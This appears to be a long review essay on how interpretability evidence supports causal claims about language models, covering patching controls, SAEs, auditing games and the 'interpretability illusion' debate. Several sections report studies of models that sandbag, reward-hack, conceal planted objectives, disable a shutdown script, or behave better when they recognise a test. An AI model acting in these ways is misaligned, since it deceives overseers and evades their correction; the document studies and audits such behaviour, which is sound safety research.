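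| Method | What researchers have to assume | Why the usual result does not test it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components account for every causal route (circuit completeness). The patch does not switch on dormant parallel routes (pathway exclusivity). The score captures the behaviour of interest (metric sufficiency). | A patch can change the score through a dormant or parallel route. |
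| Sparse autoencoders | The SAE finds the model's own features and not an arbitrary mixture (basis recoverability). The features do not split into simpler ones (atomicity). Each has one meaning (monosemanticity). The SAE captures every feature that matters causally (feature completeness). | Steering with a feature shows that it affects behaviour, not that it is one of the model's own units. |
| Causal abstraction | The match between the small model and the network survives interventions (alignment faithfulness). The search for a match finds a real one and not a statistical accident (optimisation validity). | The search can produce a high alignment score from a spurious match. |
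| Probing followed by ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace (causal locality). Ablation removes all of it (intervention completeness). The change in behaviour reflects that concept (behavioural sufficiency). | Ablation may have no effect because the model spreads the concept widely. |

These problems have occurred in practice. Later researchers found patches that worked through dormant routes, and SAE features that were missing from an SAE of a different size.

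Lin and Liu apply their list to the GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with the right name. Their criticism is rather harsh, since Kevin Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and reported that it failed. But that test doesn't show whether patching itself activated a pathway that would otherwise have stayed inactive. If Wang and colleagues had stated the assumption that it didn't, readers would have known to check.

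To find out how common such omissions are, Lin and Liu audited ten papers covering all four methods. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions in passing, and four stated none. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and three more did so in part. The other two, both written to expose weaknesses in such scores, distinguished the scores from evidence for causal claims. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions.

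Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is in the field. The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. They couldn't tell whether the full papers had sections on assumptions, so the finding of "none of 30" mainly describes the abstracts.

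The coders also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It was 0.56 for the type of claim an abstract made and 0.52 for whether the paper tested its own assumptions, but only 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed them. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper substituted a score for an assumption, and the number of papers counted as doing so ranged from 19 to 26 of the 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. They argue that low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code, but vague coding rules would have produced the same disagreement.

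Lin and Liu's argument doesn't depend on the counts, because a causal conclusion follows from an experiment only under certain conditions, however many researchers write them down. They propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether the claim is causal and name the strategy meant to identify the cause. The main text should number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. For every core assumption, it should also offer a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is wrong, or a finding that would count against it. It should then explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

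Lin and Liu take economics as their model. Economists still argue about causes, but they can direct their objections at assumptions an author has written down. An auditor could require a developer to list its assumptions too. Lin and Liu concede that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate, so the auditor would also need experiments that could prove the assumptions wrong.

### What a control has to match

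A good control can support a claim as well as undermine it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, sometimes corrects itself partway through an answer when researchers steer it off course. When the researchers ablated 26 SAE features associated with this behaviour, the model corrected itself much less. They then used the same prompts and random seeds to test the effect of ablating three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. Self-correction did not fall, and if anything it rose slightly. These results make it hard to argue that ablating any 26 similarly active features would have reduced self-correction as much.

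In another experiment, researchers altered small language models to imitate aphasia, a language impairment, and tested whether each alteration worked through a particular direction in the activations. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the suspected direction undid all nine alterations in one comparison. Random controls weakened this evidence, because in eight of the nine cases removing at least one of three random directions also undid the alteration, and in six cases each of the three did. Removing the suspected directions undid the alterations more thoroughly, but it also damaged the language of unaltered models, so it could undo an alteration without acting on its cause.

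Steering a model in a random direction can also change its outputs. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering a model towards or away from outputs labelled "social". At one setting, a random push of the same strength lowered the share of these outputs by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random push, the targeted direction raised the share by 23.7 points, and reversing it lowered the share by 17.8 points. This is evidence that the targeted direction had a specific effect, but the comparison used only one random direction, and another might have behaved differently.

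Comparing a direction with random ones misses some mistakes, however many random directions are used. Suppose researchers extract a direction for "taboo" from multiple-choice questions in which A always means taboo, B normal and C expected. Adding this direction makes the model choose A, and adding random directions doesn't. The direction may represent the concept of taboo or only the letter A. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested this distinction by reassigning the answers to different labels. On one dataset about social norms, the effect followed the original answer slot more than the meaning under all five reassignments. On another dataset, it followed the meaning. A control therefore has to remove the specific thing the claim names and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

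### The planted-cue experiment

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied this rule to three kinds of evidence at once. In the experiment, a model answers a question and then explains its answer. The explanation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or the model may build a plausible story from the answer alone. Reading the explanation can't show which happened, because a model could draw on a cause without mentioning it.

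Eftekharizadeh opened each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Three small open models answered every question with and without the sentence. Without it, they chose X about 22% of the time. Adding it raised that rate by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B, which showed that the sentence had influenced their answers. When asked why they had chosen X, the models mentioned the expert in 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of their explanations respectively.

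Eftekharizadeh still had to find out whether the cue influenced the computation behind the explanation, and tested this in three ways, each with its own control.

Attribution is a search for a few components that carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation. Such components might exist simply because some parts of a network matter for any fluent text, so the control was a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers. On one group of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of the random ones. On an independent group, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set. When the score covered the whole sequence instead of one position, a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

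Transport copies activations from the run in which the model answers into the run in which it explains. This moved the explanation score by 0.194, but copying activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the activations carried information about the cue. In a version that also controlled for text length, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Eftekharizadeh recommends reporting the general effect and the cue-specific difference separately, because a single patching score combines them.

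Recoverability was the main test. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that captured which option the cue named. It accounted for 94% to 97% of the relevant variation in questions not used for the fitting. Eftekharizadeh then erased that direction from the activations, or replaced the value along it with the value from a different cue. The score was the resulting change in the model's next-word probabilities just before the explanation began, divided by the change from rewriting the cue itself. A score of 1 would mean the intervention changed those probabilities as much as rewriting the cue did.

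This test had two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match the general shape of the activations. For the other, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and repeated the whole fitting procedure. The scrambled direction has no systematic information about which option the cue named, but anything else that the procedure tends to pick up should appear in it too. The rule for passing used the ratio

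R = |effect of the control| / |effect of the cue direction|,

and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.5. The cue direction also needed a clear effect of its own, and the control's effect had to be close to zero on the scale where 1 means rewriting the cue.

None of the three models passed. In Qwen3-1.7B, the cue direction had no measurable effect, although it captured the cue almost perfectly. In Qwen3-8B, its effect was about 0.01% of the effect of rewriting the cue. Llama-3.2-3B produced the strongest result, with a score of 0.0028 when Eftekharizadeh erased the direction. This was higher than the random direction's score in all three repetitions, and many researchers would have stopped testing there, but the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

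The strongest effect was only 0.28% of the effect of rewriting the cue, so the experiment mostly shows how to interpret very weak signals. A scrambled control might matter less where an intervention changes behaviour dramatically. The control was also imperfect, because scrambling the labels changed which pairs of options the fitting compared, which is why Eftekharizadeh calls it a stress test. Still, the experiment shows that a result can pass a random control but fail a more closely matched one.

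A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion on one measure. Replacing the value along the cue direction produced a score of 0.00047, reliably above both controls. Eftekharizadeh then compared the sizes of the edits, which can differ even when all the directions have the same length. If the activations are (10, 1), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 10, while erasing (0, 1) removes 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the edit along the random one. The cue direction may have scored higher because its edit was larger. When Eftekharizadeh erased the directions instead, the edits were about equal in size and erasing the cue direction had no clear effect.

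Results from the same model show why Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules in advance and analysed the final test data only once. Erasing the direction produced a clearly positive score of 0.0018 on an earlier batch of questions, but a score of −0.0006 on the final batch, with an interval that included zero. Without fixed rules, a researcher could have stopped at the earlier result and published it.

The design has another limitation, which affects even the pass. The models always explained the same wrong answer, X. Changing the cue to another option therefore changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with X, and either change could have caused an effect.

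### Why a failed control means "not established"

When a control reproduces an effect, the effect is no longer evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence for the opposite claim either. Eftekharizadeh edited one direction at one position in one layer, and chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which tends to be early and close to the cue's own words. The failed controls therefore leave open whether the models used the cue when explaining themselves, since they might have used it in a later layer, at several positions together, or in a form that no single direction captures.

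The difference between a claim that has not been established and one that has been shown false matters most when someone has an interest in the answer. If the hospital's developer says that a particular feature makes the assistant add warnings, and the control fails, the regulator should not rely on that feature as a safeguard. If the developer instead reports that its tests found no deceptive mechanism because every candidate failed its control, the regulator has no reason to conclude that none exists. Anyone who relies on a claim that has not been established, whether the developer or a critic, still needs evidence for it.

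Eftekharizadeh treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim, because the edits also have to be comparable and the experiment has to vary the thing the claim names.

### Checking every step of an explanation

Controls test whether a part matters for the stated reason. A developer who claims to know the whole procedure a network follows must also show that each step of the explanation corresponds to a step in the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, ICML 2025) states this requirement as axioms that an examiner can check.

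They treat an explanation as a program whose steps line up with the network's. One function translates activations into the symbols that the program uses, and another translates symbols back into activations. The four axioms they check are:

- **Prefix equivalence.** Run the program and the network from the start up to a given step. The translated activations should match the program's symbols.
- **Component equivalence.** Give one step of the program the network's own translated input. The result should match what the network computes at that step.
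- **Prefix replaceability.** Replace everything up to a given step with the program, translate back, and let the network finish. The final output should stay the same.
- **Component replaceability.** Do this for one step only, leaving the earlier steps to the network.

Each condition has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs of the relevant kind. To estimate ε, an examiner counts how often the condition fails on test inputs and reports an upper confidence bound. Testing steps one at a time is not enough because errors build up. If ten steps each fail independently on 2% of inputs, at least one will fail on about 18% of inputs (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

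Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 ways to assign true or false to the variables. The transformer was right 99.76% of the time. The researchers concluded that its first layer parses the clauses, and that 34 neurons in the second layer check assignments and activate when one makes the formula true.

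They wrote two descriptions of those neurons. The simpler one listed assignments for each neuron and predicted that the neuron fires if any of them makes the formula true. The other used decision trees, which also allow an assignment to suppress a neuron. When they replaced the network's early steps with each description, the simpler one changed the final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. But it got the neurons' actual states wrong on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees.

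An examiner who only swapped in the reconstruction and checked the answers would have preferred the worse account of what the neurons do. This case, which is simple enough to check in detail, shows the risk of relying on hand-built reconstructions alone.

Palumbo and colleagues also retested the network that adds numbers by rotation. Neel Nanda and colleagues had provided evidence much like component equivalence and component replaceability, but had not followed errors through several steps. The explanation passed all four axioms and matched perfectly on the test data, but this result depended on what counted as a match. Palumbo and colleagues got the perfect score by treating two internal states as equal if they had the same effect later on. When they instead compared the values in the second component rounded to one decimal place, ε was 1, its worst possible value.

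The axioms are presented as a minimum that may not be sufficient in every case. An explanation can satisfy them without being the only one that fits, as the two descriptions of the same neurons show. Both networks were small and trained on a single mathematical task.

### The objection that a working method needs no guarantee

Many engineers would reply that none of this matters if a method works. Concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, steering makes models refuse, and probes predict whether a statement is true. Neel Nanda and others, who take a similarly pragmatic view, recommend choosing test tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to the real goal. They would judge methods by their results on those tasks, not by how well they seem to recover the model's true concepts.

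Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the test task may not carry over. Edits to a model's knowledge can disappear when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail when the text changes. Two explanations might predict equal success on the test task while only one predicts success after deployment. How much test results reveal about deployment therefore depends on how well they rule out the other explanation, a requirement that advocates of the pragmatic view hoped to avoid. When assumptions are stated, an engineer knows what to check beforehand and what kind of failure to expect if the check goes badly.

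Méloux and colleagues add that a score on a practical benchmark also needs an uncertainty estimate and a control, such as the method's score on a network with random weights.

The reply is strongest where an examiner has to vouch for inputs that nobody has tested, as in certification. It is weaker for a tool whose mistakes can be detected in use. For example, a hospital could check a probe that flags missing warnings by comparing its flags with the conversations, and stop using it if it began to fail, without learning which direction the model really uses. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing is some evidence that a method is reliable in deployment. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict failures.

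## The case for resting findings on behaviour and records

An investigator can often establish what caused a harmful output without knowing which part of the model produced it. In the hospital case, engineers could replay the patient's conversation with and without the badly edited system prompt and count how often the model omits the warning. Supporters of the third view would base findings on tests like this and on records, and would use internal evidence only to find leads.

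### A cause that anyone can check

In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI agent changed only the parameter names, to a and b, the mistake appeared in just 1 of 30 responses, so the original names were causing most of the errors.

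The agent changed the input rather than an activation, but this is still an intervention and supports a causal claim. Anyone who can run the model can repeat it, and a judge can follow it without learning what a feature is. The agent runs up to 15 such experiments on each unexpected behaviour, at a cost of about $1 to $2. It also writes explanations, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly wrong, so they rely only on the measured outcomes.

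A feature label is much harder for an outsider to check. If the hospital's developer reports that the feature "the user is a clinician" was active, the hospital needs the model's weights and the SAE to confirm it. The label is also one person's summary of the texts that activate the feature, and someone else might summarise them differently. Developers are also cautious about such evidence. In its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability for questions that nobody can answer another way, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

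Training records can reveal causes that predate the conversation. In one published case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. An interpretability tool pointed to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. An auditor can search the data for these mismatched pairs without trusting the tool. Finding them would confirm that the data was faulty, and retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the behaviour.

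### Judging a method by what it achieves

Some researchers who now put less weight on mechanisms spent years looking for them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a safety goal, such as catching a model that hides its aims, and measures progress towards it using "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models.

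The team learned this partly from its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. Its SAEs got better at rebuilding activations from a few features, but nobody could say what a given error meant for the uses they had in mind. Tests on particular tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it recommends building a dataset to investigate questions that researchers can already state.

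The team also recommends trying simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. It did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The instructions had asked the model to allow the shutdown, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation.

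This is good evidence that unclear instructions caused the behaviour in that set-up. It doesn't rule out a weak tendency to avoid shutdown that a firm instruction overrides. To check for one, an investigator would have to test other situations.

The pragmatic approach requires internal tools to prove useful on tasks with known answers, but it doesn't require findings to rest on behaviour alone. The team uses probes and steering where they work, and it warns that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

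### Searching for planted behaviours

One such task is an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published a game in which the hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to reward. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective. Four teams are too few to compare tools, though, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

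Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran the search thousands of times. The agent investigated versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

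With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied inputs. Depending on the tool, the model under investigation then continued them as plain text (58.0% success), wrote the user's next message (53.2%) or finished an answer whose opening words the tool had supplied (51.6%).

Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, these tools reduced success by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on those trained on conversations. Steering models towards honesty had the lowest success rate, at 22.3% overall. The steered models often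 admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

The comparison somewhat favours the outside tools. The tool that has a model continue plain text suits models trained on documents, and its success rates of more than 80% on those models account for much of its lead. The agent could also direct the outside tools with hints, while three of the internal tools used a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The results show how much these versions of the tools helped this agent, and better versions or a more capable agent could change the ranking.

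### What a lead is worth

In one case from the same experiments, internal evidence worked as supporters of the third view would want. One model was sceptical of regulation only when the subject was AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. With the SAE, it saw active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, questioned the model about AI policy, and got answers that revealed the bias. Others could check the finding by asking the same questions, whether or not they accepted the feature labels.

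However, two of the outside tools led the agent to the same bias in 15 of 16 runs, so the SAE wasn't necessary. A good lead also doesn't always produce a finding. Another model hard-coded the answers to programming tests and presented the result as a complete solution. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

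Leads are also less valuable if an investigator would have thought of them anyway. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a tool that describes activations in words had suggested the cause, including the Russian reply. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models trained before the cases were published, and asked each model ten times per case for five possible explanations. For every model and case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

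This weakens the claim that internal tools supply ideas nobody would have without them. But the test covered only four cases, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An investigator with five guesses also still has to find out which is right. Internal tools might be more useful for that, or for searching large numbers of conversations for something odd.

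### When the model's own account is false

An investigator can also ask the model to explain itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how much tools that examine a model's internals add when its explanation is true, missing or false. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one based on unrelated facts.

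An AI agent saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others. In most conditions it had one extra source of information. The table gives the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points for each figure.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
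| What the model said when prompted to explain | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanation was true, and did slightly worse than having no explanation when it was false. Relevance patching, which traces a decision back through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed, improved predictions in all three groups. It helped even more in identifying the facts in the rule. When the model had learned no explanation, the agent scored 78.4 with relevance patching and 61.6 without it on a combined measure of naming the right facts and no others. These results are clear evidence that examining a model's internals can add to what its behaviour reveals.

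SAE features and circuit tracing had no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues compared the signals from different tools and found that most mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt. Relevance patching reflected which facts the model used in its decision, and an auditor could check its result by changing those facts and seeing whether the decisions changed.

Relevance patching also helped less when the agent had more behaviour to learn from. In the groups with no explanation or a false one, it improved predictions by about ten points when the agent saw three decisions, and by about four or five points when it saw ten. A simple program that saw only the ten decisions, but knew what form the rules took, scored 78.5% in the group with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. Auditors of real systems don't know the form of the rule, but they can often run far more than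 ten tests.

### What behavioural tests can miss

Critics of this view reply that different causes can produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues compare interpreting a model to meeting speakers of an unknown language, whose word for "cold" might refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical. In an audit, a model that lacks a dangerous ability and a model that hides it can give the same wrong answers.

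In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell models that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during an evaluation, from harmless ones. One team trained five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages. A second team spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging.

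The team's main mistake was relying too heavily on transcripts and prompting, where odd habits made harmless models look suspicious. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to harmless habits, and the team couldn't tell how far to trust them. In a second phase, the team could train the models further. Training on a single correct answer from an evaluation restored both sandbaggers' full abilities, but it also improved some harmless models, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. With one team and so few models, the game can't provide reliable error rates, but it does show that neither behaviour nor internals reliably support an accusation of sandbagging.

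Behavioural tests also cover only a tiny share of the inputs a model will receive. If a harmful behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who tests 1,000 typical conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If all 1,000 tests are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful conversations per million.

Well-chosen tests do better than random ones, but choosing them may require knowing what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside tests failed to detect a planted loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it favoured. Internal tools don't always solve this problem. One of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent auditing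 it find this behaviour. A tool that made the model write users' messages did help, because many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic.

The hardest problem for behavioural tests is a model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. Without this intervention on the model's internals, the test results would have given false reassurance.

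Supporters of the third view can accept this example, because the evidence was still the model's behaviour after the intervention. But it shows that they still need access to internals. The 8% also isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, since steering may change more than whether the model recognises tests.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Most of these experiments used planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave traces throughout its activations, so an investigator may see an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation and guess that it relates to the hidden behaviour. Partly for this reason, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that researchers who use specially constructed models may study quirks that don't carry over to real models.

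Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, even when researchers don't train the model to conceal it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. They then tested nine interpretability tools on the old and new versions. One tool, the logit lens, translates activations from the middle of the network directly into words. The logit lens improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the original models may have made it look worse than it is. This is only a correlation, but the researchers found a similar one in 19 models from another study.

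Karvonen and colleagues used behaviours their agent had found in ordinary conversations instead of planted ones. They asked a second AI agent to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, as renaming the parameters had. The second agent always saw the conversation, and in some conditions also had one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model tested. For Gemma-3-27B, they changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

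The researchers suggest that the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so a tool that reports it adds little. The agent needed the connection between cause and behaviour. When a change to the prompt did affect the behaviour, the descriptions from the tool that puts activations into words included that connection only 0.6% of the time.

The study excluded steering and activation patching, because an agent that could intervene would have been running the experiment instead of predicting its result. It therefore can't show what causal interventions would add. The researchers also chose behaviours whose causes a change to the prompt could reveal, and behavioural tests work best on these. Investigators need internal evidence more when no such change is available, for example when they suspect that a model recognised a test but didn't mention it.

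## Whether agreement between methods rules out rival explanations

When investigators need internal evidence, combining several methods helps only if the methods don't share a mistake. Even in a network with three internal values, the methods can all support the same wrong explanation, and researchers have reported a similar pattern in GPT-2.

### A patch that finds the wrong cause

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that returns whatever number it receives. Given an input x, it computes the hidden values A = x, B = 0 and C = x, then outputs 2B + C. The output doesn't depend on A. Changing B would change the output, but B is 0 for every input, so the output always equals C.

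Because features are directions, researchers often patch one direction instead of a whole component. They copy the activations' strength along that direction from another run and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. Suppose an investigator patches along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes A and B equally, from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1. The hidden values are (3, 0, 3) in the source run and (1, 0, 1) in the receiving run. A and B add up to 3 in the source run but only 1 in the receiving run, so the patch adds 1 to each, giving (2, 1, 1). The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

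That is the output the network would give for an input of 3, but C, which carries the input to the output, is still 1. The patch changed the output by transferring a difference in A, which has no effect, to B, which has an effect but normally never changes. An investigator who saw only the output could wrongly conclude that they had found where the network stores its input. Makelov and colleagues call A's direction disconnected and B's dormant. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 1.

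The wrong explanation would also pass other kinds of tests. An activation analysis would find a perfect match, because A + B always equals the input. A hand-built reconstruction that outputs A + B would give the right answer for every input. Activation analysis, a causal intervention and the reconstruction would therefore all support the same wrong explanation.

The investigator could discover the mistake by setting C alone to 3. The network's output would rise to 3, while the reconstruction would still give 1. Testing additional ordinary inputs wouldn't help, because A and C are equal in all of them. Another warning sign is that the patched state has B = 1, which no input can produce.

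### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small as it completed the sentences about John and Mary. The model completes these sentences using information about which name came first. The researchers searched for that information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it changes the output as intended. They searched two sites in layer 8: the layer's block of neurons, which had seemed to contribute little to the task when Kevin Wang and colleagues studied it, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

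The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

| What the researchers patched | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they don't read | 0% | 13.9% |
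| All activations at the site | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect in the block of neurons. Patching the whole block even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, removing the part that the three main name mover heads do not read made little difference, and other heads may explain the remaining 13.9%. The same search therefore found a well-supported direction in the residual stream and a doubtful one in the block of neurons.

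Blocks of neurons have room for many such directions. This block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction that changed the answer when patched, and its effect was even stronger. They argue that similar directions probably exist in any block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. However, they demonstrated this on only two tasks, and the general argument relies on simplifying assumptions.

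The other task was recalling facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model give the wrong answer to a factual prompt, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They also showed that ROME, a method of editing facts by changing a layer's weights, does almost the same thing in layers 20 to 35 as an intervention along one direction. This could explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. So if a developer removes a dangerous fact by editing one layer, that doesn't show the fact was stored in that layer.

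### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the geometry but object to calling it an illusion. They argue that the test for an illusion can reject a true cause, and they use the three-value network to prove it. Since the output is 2B + C, only changes along (0, 2, 1) affect it. The part of C's direction that points that way is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only that part from input 3 into input 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.4. C keeps only 20% of its effect, so it appears to be an illusion.

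The misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect on this calculation, so the test ranks the false cause above the true one. But the calculation leaves each part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching the direction that a part points in, which means stretching the part back to full length. Both candidates then move the output all the way to 3. Neither version of the test identifies the true cause in this network. This weakness of the example doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2, where later components read many dimensions and the test did separate the two sites.

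Wu and colleagues also consider the 46.7% effect too weak to count as a discovery. The patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they had seen success rates of around 85% using DAS on another model. They warn that a percentage fall in the logit difference can look large when the probabilities have barely changed. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half.

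In this experiment, though, the model started with a strong preference for the correct name. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 over the other name. A 46.7% fall in that difference would reduce the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters because models often divide a signal among several components, and three components with effects this large would together reverse the answer.

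The objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only mean "give the other answer". In the experiment on sentences with two names, however, Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they got similar results. Patching in the residual stream changed the model's answer as intended in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for patching in the block of neurons. Like the first team, they concluded that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two teams still disagree about what to call a direction that changes the output partly through activations that normally have no effect.

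Part of that disagreement may be impossible to settle by experiment. The block might contain two directions that both carry the information but cancel each other out. Patching one direction would then have an effect even though patching the whole block had none. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't exclude it. They also acknowledge that describing the three-value network with rotated axes puts the misleading direction in the place of the true one. Calling it misleading therefore assumes that A, B and C are the right units, and the same judgment about a real model assumes that attention heads and blocks of neurons are.

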